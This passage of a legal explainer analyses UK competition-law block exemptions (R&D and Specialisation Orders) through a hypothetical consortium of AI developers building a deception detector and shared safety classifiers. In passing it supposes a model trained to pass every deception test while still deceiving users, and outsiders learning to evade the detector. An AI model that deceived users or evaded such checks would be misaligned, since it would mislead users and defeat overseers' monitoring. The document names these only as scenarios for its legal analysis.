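Article 5 is harder to satisfy when a finding is dangerous. Suppose Cedar discovers a way to train a model that passes every known test for deception but still deceives its users. Cedar trusts Ash's security but not Dene's, and wants a term that lets any member withhold dangerous results from another. The Order makes no exception for safety, so if the term covered final results, the agreement would fail article 5 and lose the block exemption.

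Article 5 does not stop the members from keeping the finding from the public, because it gives rights only to the parties. It also covers only final results. The members could reasonably treat a deceptive model that Cedar trained along the way as experimental material rather than a final result, but they could hardly treat the finding that way, since the project set out to produce it.

The CMA also lets the parties choose the form of access, provided that the rights are sufficient for further research and commercial use. Cedar might, for example, let Dene work on the finding only on a secure computer that Cedar runs. This seems defensible if Dene can run whatever experiments it needs, but much less so if Cedar can refuse those that might help Dene compete. A delay of a few weeks to set up the computer could also be consistent with "as soon as reasonably practicable", but a delay until Cedar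 had launched its own product could not.

If none of this is enough, Cedar can keep the dangerous work out of the project or do it in a separate project without Dene. All four could also give up the block exemption and argue that the agreement qualifies individually for exemption under section 9.

Under the Order, a "party" includes the companies that control it and those it controls, for instance through more than half of the voting rights. Read literally, article 5 therefore gives access to Birch's parent company as well as to Birch, so a term that confined a dangerous finding to Birch's safety staff would need careful drafting. An investor with a minority stake and no power to manage Birch or appoint most of its board would not normally count as part of the party.

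### Existing know-how and model weights

If the parties will each use the results separately, Article 6 requires the agreement to give each party access to any existing know-how of the others that is indispensable for using the results. The owner may again charge for access, as long as the price does not effectively prevent it.

Know-how is a package of practical information gained from experience and testing. It must be significant, useful, and not generally known or easily accessible, and it must be described fully enough for someone to check that it has those qualities. An unpublished method for training a model fits this definition well.

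It is less clear whether model weights count as know-how. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together determine how it behaves. They may be secret and extremely valuable, but it is not obvious that a file of numbers counts as practical information that someone has described. The CMA has not addressed the question.

Even if weights are know-how, a developer would rarely have to share them. The CMA considers existing know-how indispensable if a party has no effective alternative way to use the results. Dene needs only its own model's weights to check that model with the new detector. But if the detector uses a copy of Ash's model to judge other models' behaviour, Dene also needs access to that copy, although paid access over the internet might be enough. The members could avoid the problem by building the detector on a model whose weights are already public.

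Ash does not have to give its partners access to all its files, but the CMA expects the parties to identify the know-how each will need from the others. In a safety project, they would do well to settle this before the research starts, because a developer may refuse to join once it learns that the detector depends on its most closely guarded training method.

Articles 5 and 6 set out what the agreement must contain, so they are easy to breach by accident. Four safety teams could sign a two-page agreement to study deception and publish everything, and still lose the exemption because they left out a clause on existing know-how.

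### Selling or using the results together

The members may prefer to exploit the results jointly, for example by making and selling a detector together. Joint exploitation can take the same three forms as joint research. The members may also divide markets or uses, so that Birch sells the detector to banks and Cedar to hospitals, or give one member an exclusive licence to make and sell it. Article 7 applies to this kind of agreement instead of article 6.

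Under article 7, the parties can jointly exploit a result only if it is indispensable for making the product or applying the technology, and is either know-how or protected by intellectual property rights. A detection method that the parties have published in full is no longer know-how, because it is generally known, but copyright may still protect its software.

A published collection of test questions is a harder case. UK law has a separate database right that protects investment in collecting and arranging data. The Research and Development Order does not include this right in its definition of intellectual property, and a newer block exemption for technology licences, *The Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026* (2026), lists it separately from "copyright and related rights". Database right alone may therefore not satisfy article 7 if developers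 want to sell such a collection together.

If the members let only Ash make the detector, Ash must fill orders from the other three. This duty does not apply if they distribute the detector jointly, or if they have agreed that only Ash may distribute it.

### Limits on research, output and sales

Article 10 lists the hardcore restrictions, any one of which removes the exemption from the whole agreement. The first is a ban on doing other research, alone or with outsiders. Whether such a ban is hardcore depends on the field of research and when the ban applies.

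| Field of the other research | During the joint project | After it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The same field or a connected one | Tolerated | Hardcore |
| An unconnected field | Hardcore | Hardcore |

The consortium could therefore forbid its members to do separate research on deception during a two-year project. This ban would probably not qualify as an ancillary restraint, but the block exemption covers it if the agreement meets the Order's other conditions. The ban may still be unwise for safety reasons, since four independent teams might find something that one joint team misses. The members should also set an end date, because a ban tied to a project that never finishes could last indefinitely, and the CMA might well intervene.

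Limits on output or sales are also hardcore restrictions, which rules out most ways of adding a pause to a research agreement. Suppose the four promise not to release new models until the project has produced a reliable detector. Each would be limiting its sales, even if the promise lasted only six months. Putting the promise in a side letter would not avoid article 10, which also covers restrictions that work indirectly or together with other factors under the parties' control.

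The Order makes exceptions to the rule on output only for agreements that provide for joint exploitation. The parties may set production targets if they make the resulting product together, and sales targets if a joint team or a third party sells it for them. They may also divide the commercial work and agree not to sell competing products while they exploit the results jointly. These exceptions would let the four plan how many copies of their detector to make, but would not cover a limit on the release of the models it is supposed to check.

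A limit on the size of new models is harder to classify. If the companies would otherwise have trained and sold larger models, an agreed cap looks like a limit on output. Training a model is also research, and one could argue that it is connected with the study of deception, in which case the Order might allow a restriction on it during the project. But a group that relied on that argument would be taking a serious risk.

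The rest of the list matters only if the members sell or license what they develop:

- They may not fix the price of the detector, except the price to immediate customers when a joint team or a third party distributes it for all of them.
- They may not restrict passive sales, which are mainly sales to customers who approach the seller. An exclusive licence to one of the parties is allowed.
- They may stop each other from actively seeking customers only where they have allocated those customers, or the area, exclusively to one party.
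- They may not refuse orders from customers who would resell the detector elsewhere in the UK, or make it hard for people to buy it from other resellers.

The CMA regards an agreement containing a hardcore restriction as likely to breach the Chapter I prohibition and unlikely to satisfy section 9. The parties may try to prove otherwise, because the restriction does not make the agreement automatically unlawful.

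### Terms that lose only their own protection

Article 12 treats two other kinds of term, called excluded restrictions, more leniently. If a court can separate such a term from the rest of the agreement, only that term loses the exemption, and the parties must assess it individually. The CMA does not presume it to be unlawful.

One is a promise not to challenge the validity of a partner's intellectual property after the research or the agreement has ended. The CMA reasons that the parties may have information showing that a right was granted in error, and should be free to use it. The agreement may still let the other parties end it if one party brings a challenge.

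The other is a promise not to license the results to outsiders. Developers might want this for safety reasons, for instance if anyone who studied the detector could learn how to evade it. The promise is acceptable if the agreement provides for at least one party to exploit the results in the UK. Using the technology in the UK is enough, so the members could satisfy the rule by providing that Birch will run the detector on its models in London. If they planned never to use the method, the promise would be an excluded restriction.

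### The CMA's powers and the life of the Order

The CMA can ask a party in writing for information about its agreement. The party has ten working days to reply, counting the day it receives the request, unless the CMA agrees in writing to a longer period. If the party fails to reply without a reasonable excuse, the CMA may cancel the agreement's exemption. Developers that rely on the Order would therefore be sensible to keep their assessment of each condition on file.

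The CMA can cancel an exemption for a failure to reply or because the agreement does not satisfy section 9, but it must first give the parties notice and consider their response. The exemption protects the agreement until the cancellation takes effect. A breach of article 5, 6, 7 or 10 is riskier for the parties because it ends the exemption without any decision by the CMA, and they may discover this only when defending a claim for damages.

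The Secretary of State made two small changes to the Research and Development Order through *The Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026*, with effect from 1 May 2026. The first added Scottish procurement rules to the definition of passive sales, which include sales made by bidding for public contracts. The second removed a cross-reference to an EU regulation on technology licences that expired at the end of April. The rules on access, independent research and output did not change.

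The Secretary of State must publish the first review of the Order by 31 December 2027, and further reviews at least every five years. The Order expires at the end of 2035. Until then, developers that operate in both the UK and the EU must follow two sets of rules. Mills & Reeve's *New rules provide opportunities for R&D in the health & care sector* (2023) warned that differences between the two could add to compliance work.

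### The consortium's research agreement

Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dene draft a two-year agreement to develop a deception detector. Its terms match the Order as follows.

1. **Joint research (articles 2 and 3).** Ash studies how training produces deception, Birch designs the tests, Cedar looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and Dene runs the trials. Each of them does research, so they have validly divided the work.
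2. **Access to results (article 5).** Every member may use the final results in its research and its products as soon as they are ready. The members will not publish the weaknesses they find in the detector, but none of them may withhold a weakness from the others.
3. **Existing know-how (article 6).** The detector needs a method that Ash already uses to record a model's internal activity. Ash will license it to each of the others for £1 million a year. In a market worth £10 billion, that is a third of 1% of Dene's revenue. A fee of £50 million would take a sixth of it, and would probably be high enough to prevent access.
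4. **Joint exploitation (article 7).** Each member will use the detector on its own models, so this article does not apply.
5. **Hardcore restrictions (article 10).** The members may not do separate research on detecting deception until the project ends. They remain free to decide what models to train, when to release them, whom to sell them to and what to charge.
6. **Excluded restrictions (article 12).** Any member may license the detector to outsiders or challenge another member's patents.

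The agreement meets every condition that applies to its terms. It could still fail the market-share limit if the four parties' share has to be measured in the market for advanced models, where they together hold 51%.

Suppose the members extend the ban on separate research until a year after the project ends, to give the joint detector time to become established. The extension is a hardcore restriction, so the whole agreement loses the exemption, including the access rights, the division of work and the original two-year ban. The members cannot save the rest by arguing that the extra year is severable, as they could with an excluded restriction. The simplest remedy is to delete the extension before they sign.

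### Research that does not qualify

A research agreement outside the Order may still be lawful. In another of the CMA's examples, two makers of a vehicle component combine their research to improve it. They have 15% and 20% of the market, and their combined 35% is too high for the Order to apply. But they have three other significant competitors, the component is replaced every three to five years, and one of the major makers has released a new version in each of the last three years. The two will also keep making and selling the component separately. The CMA thinks the venture is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably and, if it does, likely to satisfy section 9.

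Ash and Cedar, with 36% between them, could make a similar argument about research to improve a safety feature of their existing models. They would need evidence that other developers are improving the same feature, since a rival that frequently releases models may still neglect safety.

The CMA takes a much stricter view of two companies that are each about 18 months from selling an entirely new electronic component. No one else is developing the component or is able to. The companies form a joint venture to finish one company's prototype in less than a year, and the other company abandons its own. Each will sell the component separately, but the CMA still expects the agreement to be prohibited. Customers would get the product a little earlier but lose the competition between two designs, and the time saved is unlikely to make up for that loss.

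Developers could be in the same position if two of them were close to finishing the only reliable deception detectors and agreed to continue with only one. They would have a better case for combining their projects early on, when neither knew whether its method would work and several other groups were trying. According to the CMA, an agreement to give up a project that is lawful when made, because enough rivals have projects of their own, remains lawful even if all those rivals later fail. But terms that the parties could still reverse, such as an arrangement to sell the detector together, might become unlawful as the competition disappeared.

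The CMA treats a research agreement as a restriction by object if the parties use it mainly to delay products, coordinate the features of products outside the project or hold back improvements to what they have developed together. If the members of a safety project spent most of their meetings agreeing on when to release their commercial models, the CMA could treat the project as a cover for that agreement, even if the research was good.

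## Market-share limits and the count of rival research efforts

The terms of the research agreement that Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dene drafted meet the conditions of *The Competition Act 1998 (Research and Development Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2022*. Whether the block exemption covers the agreement now depends on two tests in Articles 8 and 9. Parties that compete to sell existing products or technologies must have a combined market share of no more than 25%. Parties that compete to create something new must show that at least three outside efforts to do the same research remain, counting outsiders able to start one.

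The CMA presumes that below a certain level of market power, the benefits of joint research generally outweigh the harm to competition. The market-share limit and the count of rival research efforts are rough tests of whether the parties are below that level. An agreement may have to pass one test, both or neither, depending on how its parties compete.

### The 25% limit

The share limit applies if at least two of the parties are actual or potential competitors when they sign. An actual competitor already supplies something that the research results could improve, substitute or replace. A potential competitor is one that, without the agreement, would probably make the investment needed to supply such a thing within three years.

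The relevant market is the market for the existing products or technologies that the results could improve, substitute or replace, provided that at least two of the parties compete in it or could soon do so. Suppose for now that this is a UK market for advanced AI models. Birch, Cedar and Dene have a combined share of 21%, which is under the limit. Ash has 30% by itself, so any project between Ash and a rival exceeds the limit. This is true even if the rival is a start-up that has never sold a model, because the limit also applies to potential competitors.

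The parties' combined share must not exceed 25% of *any* relevant market, so they can be within the limit in a broad market but over it in a narrow one. Suppose customers spend £10 billion a year on advanced models, including £2 billion on coding tools, which form a separate market. Birch sells £600 million of these tools and Cedar £100 million. Together they have 18% of all model sales but 35% of the coding market, which is over the limit. If Birch were the only party with any prospect of selling coding tools, that market would not count, however large Birch's share.

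When one company pays another to do research, their combined share also includes the shares of any other companies with which the paying company has research agreements on the same product or technology. If Birch pays Cedar to develop a detector, their combined share is 18%. If Birch has a similar agreement with an outside developer that holds 10%, the total is 28% and the agreement with Cedar exceeds the limit. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), the EU's block exemption for research agreements, has a similar rule. Its recitals explain that a company that finances several competitors' projects might shut others out of the market, particularly if it obtains exclusive rights to the results.

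### Measuring shares in a fast-growing market

Under article 9 of the Order, the parties calculate their shares from the value of sales in the previous calendar year. If they cannot obtain sales values, they may estimate their shares from other reliable information, such as the number of units sold or spending on research. If the previous year does not represent a company's position, they use the average of its shares over the last three years.

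Sales are a poor measure of some AI developers' market position. A company that gives its model away earns nothing from it directly, and one that builds its model into a search engine or office software may not charge for it separately. Either could have millions of users but a tiny share of sales. Research spending is not necessarily a better measure. If Dene spends £1.5 billion of the industry's £6 billion research budget, its share by that measure is 25% instead of 3%, and it could not work with any competitor that spends money on research. The parties may not choose whichever figure suits them, since the Order allows the substitute only where sales values are unavailable.

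The date of the calculation can also change the result. A group that calculates its share on 31 December 2026 uses sales from 2025, but a day later it uses sales from 2026. If Birch, Cedar and Dene had 21% in 2025 and 27% in 2026, they would be within the market-share limit in December but over it in January.

The three-year average is unlikely to help a company that is growing quickly. The CMA gives examples of unrepresentative years: a year without the usual large orders, a sudden shock to supply or demand, or a year in which a company won or lost a contract that makes up much of the market. A developer whose share rose from 2% to 7% and then 18% has an average of 9%, but it would struggle to argue that its latest year is unrepresentative, because 18% is probably the best guide to its present strength.

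In technology markets, where companies license technology, the CMA calculates market shares from the sales of products that use the technology. A licensor's share includes its licensees' sales. The CMA prefers this method because royalty figures are hard to obtain and may understate how widely companies use the technology.

Businesses raised some of these difficulties before the Order existed. The CMA's *UK competition law* (2022), its recommendation to ministers on the Order, records Nokia's complaint that research agreements often concern markets that do not exist yet or have unclear boundaries. Among law firms, Baker McKenzie wanted a higher limit or none, while Dentons thought 25% was still appropriate. The CMA kept the limit as a safeguard against exempting harmful agreements between competitors. It also rejected a special exemption for small and medium-sized businesses, because a fairly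 small company can have significant market power.

In 2025 the CMA proposed a more flexible rule for technology licences. It opened a consultation in March, and Verdict reports that its final recommendation would let companies qualify for exemption either by meeting market-share limits or by showing that at least three independently controlled technologies could substitute for their own. According to Lewis Silkin's *CMA makes recommendation on the future of the technology transfer block exemption* (2025), the CMA also recommended giving companies that outgrow the share limits three years' grace instead of two, which the law firm thought would help novel technologies in particular. Parties to a research agreement have no such choice. If they compete to sell existing products, they must meet the 25% market-share limit even if dozens of outsiders are doing similar research.

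### Whether a safety technique improves the model

All these calculations assume that the relevant market is the market for advanced models. If that is right, the four consortium members exceed the limit with a combined share of 51%. But the limit applies to that market only if the results of their research could improve, substitute for or replace the models themselves.

The results might instead be "new", meaning that the product or technology does not exist when the parties sign the agreement and would create its own market rather than improve or replace something already available. The CMA gives the example of a vaccine against a virus for which no vaccine exists. The project might also be an R&D cluster, if its aim is too broad to define as a specific product or technology. For new products and clusters, the test under the Order is based on the number of rival research efforts instead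 of market share.

There is a good argument that a deception detector improves the models. The Order refers to products "capable of being improved", which suggests that the parties' intentions do not matter. Each member plans to run the detector on its own models and would presumably correct the faults it finds, giving its customers a more honest model. Where customers care about honesty, this is an improvement in quality.

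The opposing argument is that a detector only measures a model, just as a crash test only measures a car's safety. Any improvement to the model comes from later changes, which each member of the consortium will make separately. If every tool that helped a company build a better product counted as an improvement to that product, few technologies would count as new. On this view, the detector belongs in the market for detectors, or creates that market if no other detectors exist.

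The CMA's guidance on agreements outside the block exemption gives this view some support. Where research concerns an important component, the CMA considers the market for the final product only if the component is technically or economically key to that product and a party has market power in the final product. This does not change the Order's definitions, but it suggests that the CMA would not treat every input as part of the product it helps to make. By this reasoning, the market for models is more likely to be relevant if a detector blocks deceptive answers before users see them than if a safety team runs it before a model's release.

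| What the consortium sets out to produce | Test | Likely result for all four |
|---|---|---|
| A training method that makes their models less deceptive | 25% of the market for advanced models | Fail, with 51% |
| A better version of detectors that other companies already sell | 25% of the market for detectors | Pass, if the four sell few or no detectors |
| A detector that would create a new market | At least three outside efforts or able outsiders | Depends on the count |
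| An understanding of why models deceive people | At least three outside efforts or able outsiders | Depends on the count |

A group would therefore be better off improving a product others already sell than inventing one, provided the product is separate from the group's own models. The consortium's agreement combines a study of deception with work on a detector, so its members could not be sure which row applies. A cautious adviser would assume the market for models is relevant whenever the results will go into the models or their training. The narrower view is reasonable for a detector that developers use only in testing, but none of the CMA's examples of research agreements involves AI.

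The boundaries of the market for models are uncertain too. Competition authorities generally group products that customers regard as interchangeable because of their characteristics, prices and uses. A company that buys access to a model for its own software may not see a chatbot subscription as a substitute, but it might well switch to a model that it can download. The market may also be larger than the UK, and the parties would then have to use sales across that wider area. The CMA does not address these questions in its guidance on research agreements and instead refers businesses to its general guidance on market definition. The consortium's figures assume a single UK market and would be very different if that were wrong.

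### Counting rival research

If the results would be new, or the project is an R&D cluster, the count of rival research efforts applies when at least two of the parties are competing in innovation. A company competes in innovation if it is already doing its own research with substantially the same aim, or on the same or a substitutable new product. It also does so if it would be able and likely to start such research without the agreement. If Ash were the only member able to study deception on its own, the count would not apply.

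Where the count applies, the parties must identify at least three comparable research efforts by outsiders, or outsiders able to start one, in any combination. For instance, one existing effort and two outsiders able to start their own would be enough. The rule covers agreements made since 1 January 2024.

The CMA said in 2022 that it wanted this test because market shares mean little when the research is likely to be aimed at a market that does not exist yet. It also wanted to keep the exemption from covering an agreement between the only companies able to do the research.

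Suppose there are six comparable efforts to detect deception, and the four members of the consortium each run one. A project that joins all four leaves only two outside efforts, so it fails the test unless the members can identify another outsider able to do the work. They could start with the companies that hold the other 49% of the market for models. If Birch, Cedar and Dene go ahead without Ash, three outside efforts remain, including Ash's, and the project passes.

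The parties count research efforts rather than companies, so two outside laboratories working together on one project count as one. An effort does not count if any party takes part in it or pays for it. This exclusion could matter a good deal in AI safety. If Birch funds a university's project on deception, the consortium cannot count that project among its rivals, although a list of research in the field would include it.

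To decide whether an outside effort is comparable, the parties consider:

- its size, stage and timing
- the money, staff, intellectual property and know-how behind it, and the researchers' record
- whether the outsider could use the results in the UK, directly or indirectly, and how likely it is to do so.

The CMA asks whether a rival research effort puts competitive pressure on the parties, and the effort need not match theirs on every factor. Research six to eight years from the market may not be comparable with research one year away, though the organisation doing it might still count as an able outsider. AI develops so quickly that a much smaller gap could matter.

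To count an outsider as able to run a rival research effort, the parties need evidence such as a research plan, available funding or low barriers to entry. They can use press releases, published business plans and the trade press. Strong profits are not enough unless something connects them to this kind of research. During the CMA's consultation on the draft guidance, the City of London Law Society asked for more clarity about the evidence needed. The final guidance gives these examples but does not specify how much evidence is enough. A developer that has trained a large model and published research on a similar safety problem would be a strong candidate, since it has shown that it has the resources and the interest.

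### Universities, charities and the AI Security Institute

Much AI safety research takes place outside the companies that sell models. Universities, charities and the government's AI Security Institute do not usually sell products, so it is less clear that they could use the results in the UK.

The Order does not seem to exclude universities, charities or the Institute. It defines a third party as a "person" other than a party to the agreement, and that person need not be a business. Exploiting results includes licensing intellectual property, applying a technology and passing on the know-how needed to apply it. For example, a university could license a detection method to a British company, a charity could distribute a detector as free software, and the Institute could use one when it tests models.

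It is harder to show that academics and the Institute do comparable research or could do it independently. Two academics without access to a large model would put little competitive pressure on the consortium, but a well-funded university group could do serious work on models whose weights are public. If the Institute's research on deception depended on voluntary access to the consortium's models, the members could end it by withdrawing that access, so the CMA might doubt its independence. If the members took part in the Institute's research, that research would not count. The members could reasonably cite such bodies alongside commercial rivals, but it would be risky to rely on one of them as the third effort they need.

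UK Research and Innovation, the public body that directs research funding, told the CMA that universities did not generally see their research agreements with businesses as agreements between actual or potential competitors. This is a good reason to expect few problems with the 25% limit when one of the parties is a university. The requirement to count rival research efforts covers more agreements, because it applies to parties that compete only in research. If Ash funds a university that already has its own project on deception, the two might be competing in innovation, and would then need three rival efforts besides their own. The CMA's example of a pesticide producer and a university does not settle whether they are, because the research in that example improves an existing ingredient.

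### The difference from the EU rule

The EU also has a 25% limit for parties that compete over existing products, but it does not count rival research efforts. Parties that compete only in innovation can benefit from its block exemption whatever their market share. The European Commission reasoned that their agreements eliminate competition in innovation only in exceptional circumstances, and that it can withdraw the exemption in those cases.

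According to Clifford Chance's *The new EU and UK competition regimes for horizontal cooperation agreements* (2023), the Commission had proposed a similar count in a 2022 draft. The draft would have required parties that could do the research independently to verify that there were at least three competing efforts. Respondents heavily criticised this as unworkable because parties would have needed evidence of competitors' early research, and the Commission dropped it. By then the UK had made its own Order, which is easier to satisfy than the Commission's draft because parties can also count outsiders that could do the research but have not begun.

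If the consortium's detector is new and only two outsiders could develop one, the EU exemption covers the agreement, provided that it meets the other conditions, but the UK exemption does not. If the detector instead improves the members' models, their 51% market share is too high for either exemption.

### When both tests apply

An agreement must pass every test that applies to it. Suppose the consortium plans to improve the safety filters in its members' current models and also to study why models deceive people. The work on filters concerns existing products, so the 25% limit applies. The study is an R&D cluster, so there must also be at least three rival research efforts outside the consortium. The members' market share is above the limit, so the whole agreement would lose the exemption however many rival efforts there were.

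Birch, Cedar and Dene could pass both tests, with a combined market share of 21% and three outside research efforts. All four members could instead put the filters and the study in separate agreements, so that if the filter agreement failed a test, the study agreement would not be affected. This would work only if the agreements were separate in practice. If the members could not carry out the study without working on the filters together, the CMA might well treat the two contracts as one agreement.

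Calling a project an R&D cluster may not be enough to avoid the market-share limit, because under the Order the limit can apply to products obtained through a cluster. If the members can already tell that their study will improve the models they sell, the CMA could argue that they must meet the 25% limit as well as the required count of rival research efforts.

### Parents, subsidiaries and investors

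A party's market share includes the shares of its connected undertakings, which are broadly the companies it controls, those that control it and other companies under the same control. One company is connected to another if it has any of these powers, directly or indirectly:

- to exercise more than half of the voting rights
- to appoint more than half of the board
- to manage the other company's affairs.

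Many AI developers have large investors that also sell models, so these rules could easily decide whether a group passes. Suppose a technology company with 20% of the market owns 40% of Dene's voting shares but cannot appoint most of Dene's board and has no right to manage Dene. The investor and Dene are not connected, so Birch, Cedar and Dene still have a combined share of 21%. If the investor gained the power to appoint most of Dene's board before the three signed, their combined share would be 41%.

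A minority stake therefore usually leaves the two market shares separate, even if the investor is also Dene's largest customer or supplies most of its computing power. Exceptions include a minority investor that has a contractual right to manage the company or shares control with others. The investor's influence could also matter if the parties had to assess the agreement's actual effects on competition.

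Where two or more companies jointly control another, article 9 divides that company's market share equally between them. Suppose Birch and an outsider jointly control a business that has 6% of the market for models. Birch adds 3%, which brings the combined share of Birch, Cedar and Dene to 24%. If Birch controlled the business alone, it would add all 6%, and the combined share would exceed the limit at 27%.

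### How long the exemption lasts

The parties apply both tests when they sign. If they pass, the exemption lasts until the research ends, even if their market share grows or the outside projects fail. Birch, Cedar and Dene could reach a 40% share during a two-year project and keep the exemption. It might not survive if they admitted Ash halfway through, because the four would arguably be making a new agreement.

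If each party uses the results separately, the exemption ends when the research does. This matters to the consortium because the other members need a licence of Ash's know-how to run the detector. Any restrictive terms of that licence that continued after the project would need another legal basis.

If the agreement provides for joint exploitation, the exemption continues for seven years after the first resulting product or technology goes on the UK market. That period covers everything the project produces, so if the members sold a basic detector while they worked on a better one, the better one would have less than seven years of exemption left when it was released. The members can also agree on joint exploitation later, in a separate contract between the same parties, but the original research agreement must have met the Order's conditions.

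After seven years, the exemption continues only while the parties have no more than 25% of the market to which the product belongs. If the consortium sold a detector, its members would now measure their share of the market for detectors rather than the market that the detector was supposed to improve. If they were within the limit when the seven years ended but exceeded it later, they would keep the exemption for two full calendar years after the year in which they first exceeded it.

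The Order expires at the end of 2035, so a product that reaches the UK market in 2029 or later cannot have the full seven years unless ministers extend or replace the Order. A detector that went on sale in June 2030 would have about five and a half years.

### Agreements above the limits

An agreement that fails either test when the parties sign it gets no automatic protection, but it is not presumed illegal, and the parties can still assess it individually. The CMA sets no market share above which it presumes that a research agreement creates market power, but it expects more harm the stronger the parties' combined position is.

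The CMA considers that research agreements without joint exploitation generally do not restrict competition by effect, unless they appreciably reduce competition in innovation. Where research would improve existing products, the CMA expects it to affect price, quality or variety only if the parties have a strong position, entry is difficult and other competitors cannot constrain them. The four members have just over half of the assumed market, so they could not dismiss the concern that their position is strong, and they would need to show that other developers could still compete with them.

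For early research, the CMA may look at each project's aims, each team's specialisms and past results, and measures such as research spending or patent citations. Patents would be weak evidence about safety teams that publish their methods instead of patenting them. Published results and each team's computing power would probably better indicate who could match the consortium's work.

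## Shared testing services and licensed safety tools

Once Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dene know how to detect deception, they may want a joint team to test every new model they build. They may also want to share a misuse classifier, a program that blocks users' requests for help with, say, a cyberattack. This work is usually production rather than research, so the block exemption for it is the Specialisation Order (formally the *Competition Act 1998 (Specialisation Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2022*), which has a market-share limit of 20% instead of 25%.

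### Where research ends and production begins

The Specialisation Order defines production as making goods or preparing services, which means the work done before customers receive a service. Building and maintaining a classifier seems close to the CMA's example of creating or running a platform through which a service will be provided. The Order covers the separate stage of providing the service to customers only if the parties distribute the service jointly.

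Testing is harder to classify, because the Research and Development Order lists the technical testing of products as research. A joint team that tested every new model could claim to be doing research for as long as it existed. That is fair if the tests are experimental and the members use what they learn to design better ones. It is less convincing if the team runs a settled set of tests on request and sends back a score. Developers may not want the research label anyway, because if Birch's scores counted as final results, article 5 of the Order would require the agreement to give Cedar and Dene access to them.

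*The Competition Act 1998 (Research and Development Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2022* can also cover joint production that exploits the results of the parties' own joint research. Suppose Birch, Cedar and Dene, with 21% of the market, develop a classifier to improve their models and then produce it together. The 25% limit applies to both stages, as long as the joint production meets the Order's conditions on exploiting results. If they instead run an existing classifier together, they have no joint research to exploit and must rely on the Specialisation Order, but their market share is too high to qualify.

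### Buying from a rival, dividing the work or producing together

In a unilateral specialisation agreement, one party wholly or partly stops making a product and buys it from another, which agrees to make and supply it. Dene might close its testing team and buy its tests from Birch. Dene need not dismiss its testers, because the CMA accepts a cut in production without a cut in capacity. But the Order does not cover the purchase if Dene keeps testing as much as before and buys extra tests from Birch. This is a drawback for safety, since a second team may catch what the first one missed. The parties would have to assess the purchase individually under competition law. Their risk would be low, because the CMA thinks companies with a combined market share of up to 20% are unlikely in most cases to have market power, and Birch and Dene together have 15%.

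In a reciprocal agreement, the parties divide the work and buy from each other. Birch could test both companies' models for help with cyberattacks, while Cedar tested them for help with biological weapons. The agreement must require them to supply each other. The CMA describes two manufacturers that each make the same two products and agree to make one each, without supplying each other. It treats this as a restriction by object because each company leaves a market to the other, and notes that either could have chosen to specialise alone. Two developers would be in the same position if they agreed that one would stop selling fraud detectors and the other would stop selling child-safety filters, and neither supplied the other.

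Joint production does not require any party to stop its own production. The Order leaves "joint" undefined for production, so the parties can use a jointly owned company, a shared team or a looser arrangement. Because Birch and Cedar could run a joint evaluation service and still keep their own testers, joint production is probably the best fit for most shared safety work.

Developers that test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, may not fit any of these definitions. The CMA's closest example is a swap between two chemical producers, one in Scotland and one in England. Each buys from the other's plant to supply its own customers near that plant, which saves on transport. The Specialisation Order does not cover the swap, but the CMA would not typically object to it. The CMA does object to the companies sharing their production and transport costs, because they could have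 agreed on a price formula without doing so.

### Tools that developers never sell

Many safety tools are used only by the company that built them. They can still be products under the Specialisation Order, which covers intermediate goods and services, meaning those a company uses to make something else. In one of the CMA's examples, two companies each make an ingredient purely for their own use and then agree to make it jointly. The CMA treats the ingredient as an intermediate product and applies the 20% limit to the markets for the companies' final products. By the same reasoning, a classifier that a developer runs on its own model is a product even if nobody sells classifiers, and the 20% limit applies to the market for models.

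A test that a developer runs once before release is less obviously an input than a classifier that checks every request. Still, a developer that refuses to release untested models cannot supply a model without the test. The parties should therefore assume that the market for models is relevant here too, even though they could reasonably argue that a detector used only in testing does not "improve" a model under the Research and Development Order.

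It is less certain whether Dene could rely on the Order if it gave up its own testing team and used Birch's. Unilateral and reciprocal agreements must be between companies "active on the same product market". If this means the market for testing, Birch and Dene probably do not meet this condition, because each has only ever tested its own models. In the ingredient example, the CMA says that the two companies are not actual competitors in the ingredient.

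However, the Order does not say that the shared market must be the one for the product that a party gives up, and Birch and Dene both sell models. The CMA's reason for requiring supply also supports Dene's position, because the CMA wants to prevent a party from leaving the market downstream of production entirely, and Dene would go on selling models. Dene therefore has the stronger argument, but none of the CMA's examples of production agreements involves in-house testing.

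### Applying the 20% limit

The parties' combined share of any relevant market must not exceed 20%, and they measure it in much the same way as for research. The CMA explains that the limit also covers the final product because companies that control an ingredient could withhold it from competitors or charge them more for it.

| Members | Share of the market for models | Joint research to improve models (25%) | Joint production of a tool for models (20%) |
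|---|---|---|---|
| Birch and Cedar | 18% | Pass | Pass |
| Birch, Cedar and Dene | 21% | Pass | Fail |
| Ash and Dene | 33% | Fail | Fail |
| All four | 51% | Fail | Fail |

The limit on production applies throughout the agreement, unlike the limit on joint research, which the parties check when they sign. If the parties were within the production limit when they signed and exceed it later, they keep the exemption for two full calendar years after the year in which they first exceeded it. If Birch and Cedar sign in 2027 with 18% and first exceed 20% in 2028, their exemption lasts until the end of 2030. Birch, Cedar and Dene would get no grace period, because they would start at 21%.

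The Specialisation Order expires at the end of 2035, like the Research and Development Order.

### Prices, capacity and exclusive supply

A specialisation agreement loses the whole exemption if its object is to fix the prices charged to outsiders, limit output or sales, or allocate markets or customers. The Specialisation Order makes exceptions for terms that the cooperation needs. Companies that produce jointly may set the capacity and output of what they make together. If one party makes a product for another, they may agree on the quantity. If the parties distribute the product jointly, they may set sales targets and the price charged to immediate customers.

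Birch and Cedar could therefore decide that their joint service will test 40 models a year, but not how many models each company will release. They should be careful about combining terms, because the Order also covers restrictions that work indirectly. If the service could test only four models a year, and both companies had promised to release only models it had tested, the CMA could argue that the real object was to limit releases.

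The Order lets the parties promise not to supply competitors outside the agreement, so Birch and Cedar could refuse to sell their classifier to Ash. If the classifier blocked attacks that other tools missed, Ash's users would be less safe without it, but the exemption would continue unless the CMA cancelled it. The parties may also promise to buy only from each other. A developer would be unwise to promise this for safety tests, because it could not get a second opinion from an independent tester.

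### Shared tools above the limit

Birch, Cedar and Dene may still be able to share an existing classifier lawfully. The CMA does not presume that a production agreement outside the Order restricts competition, and it says that a market share slightly above 20% does not necessarily mean the market is highly concentrated. It also sees less risk in growing or changing markets, where companies compete by launching new products, and AI is such a market.

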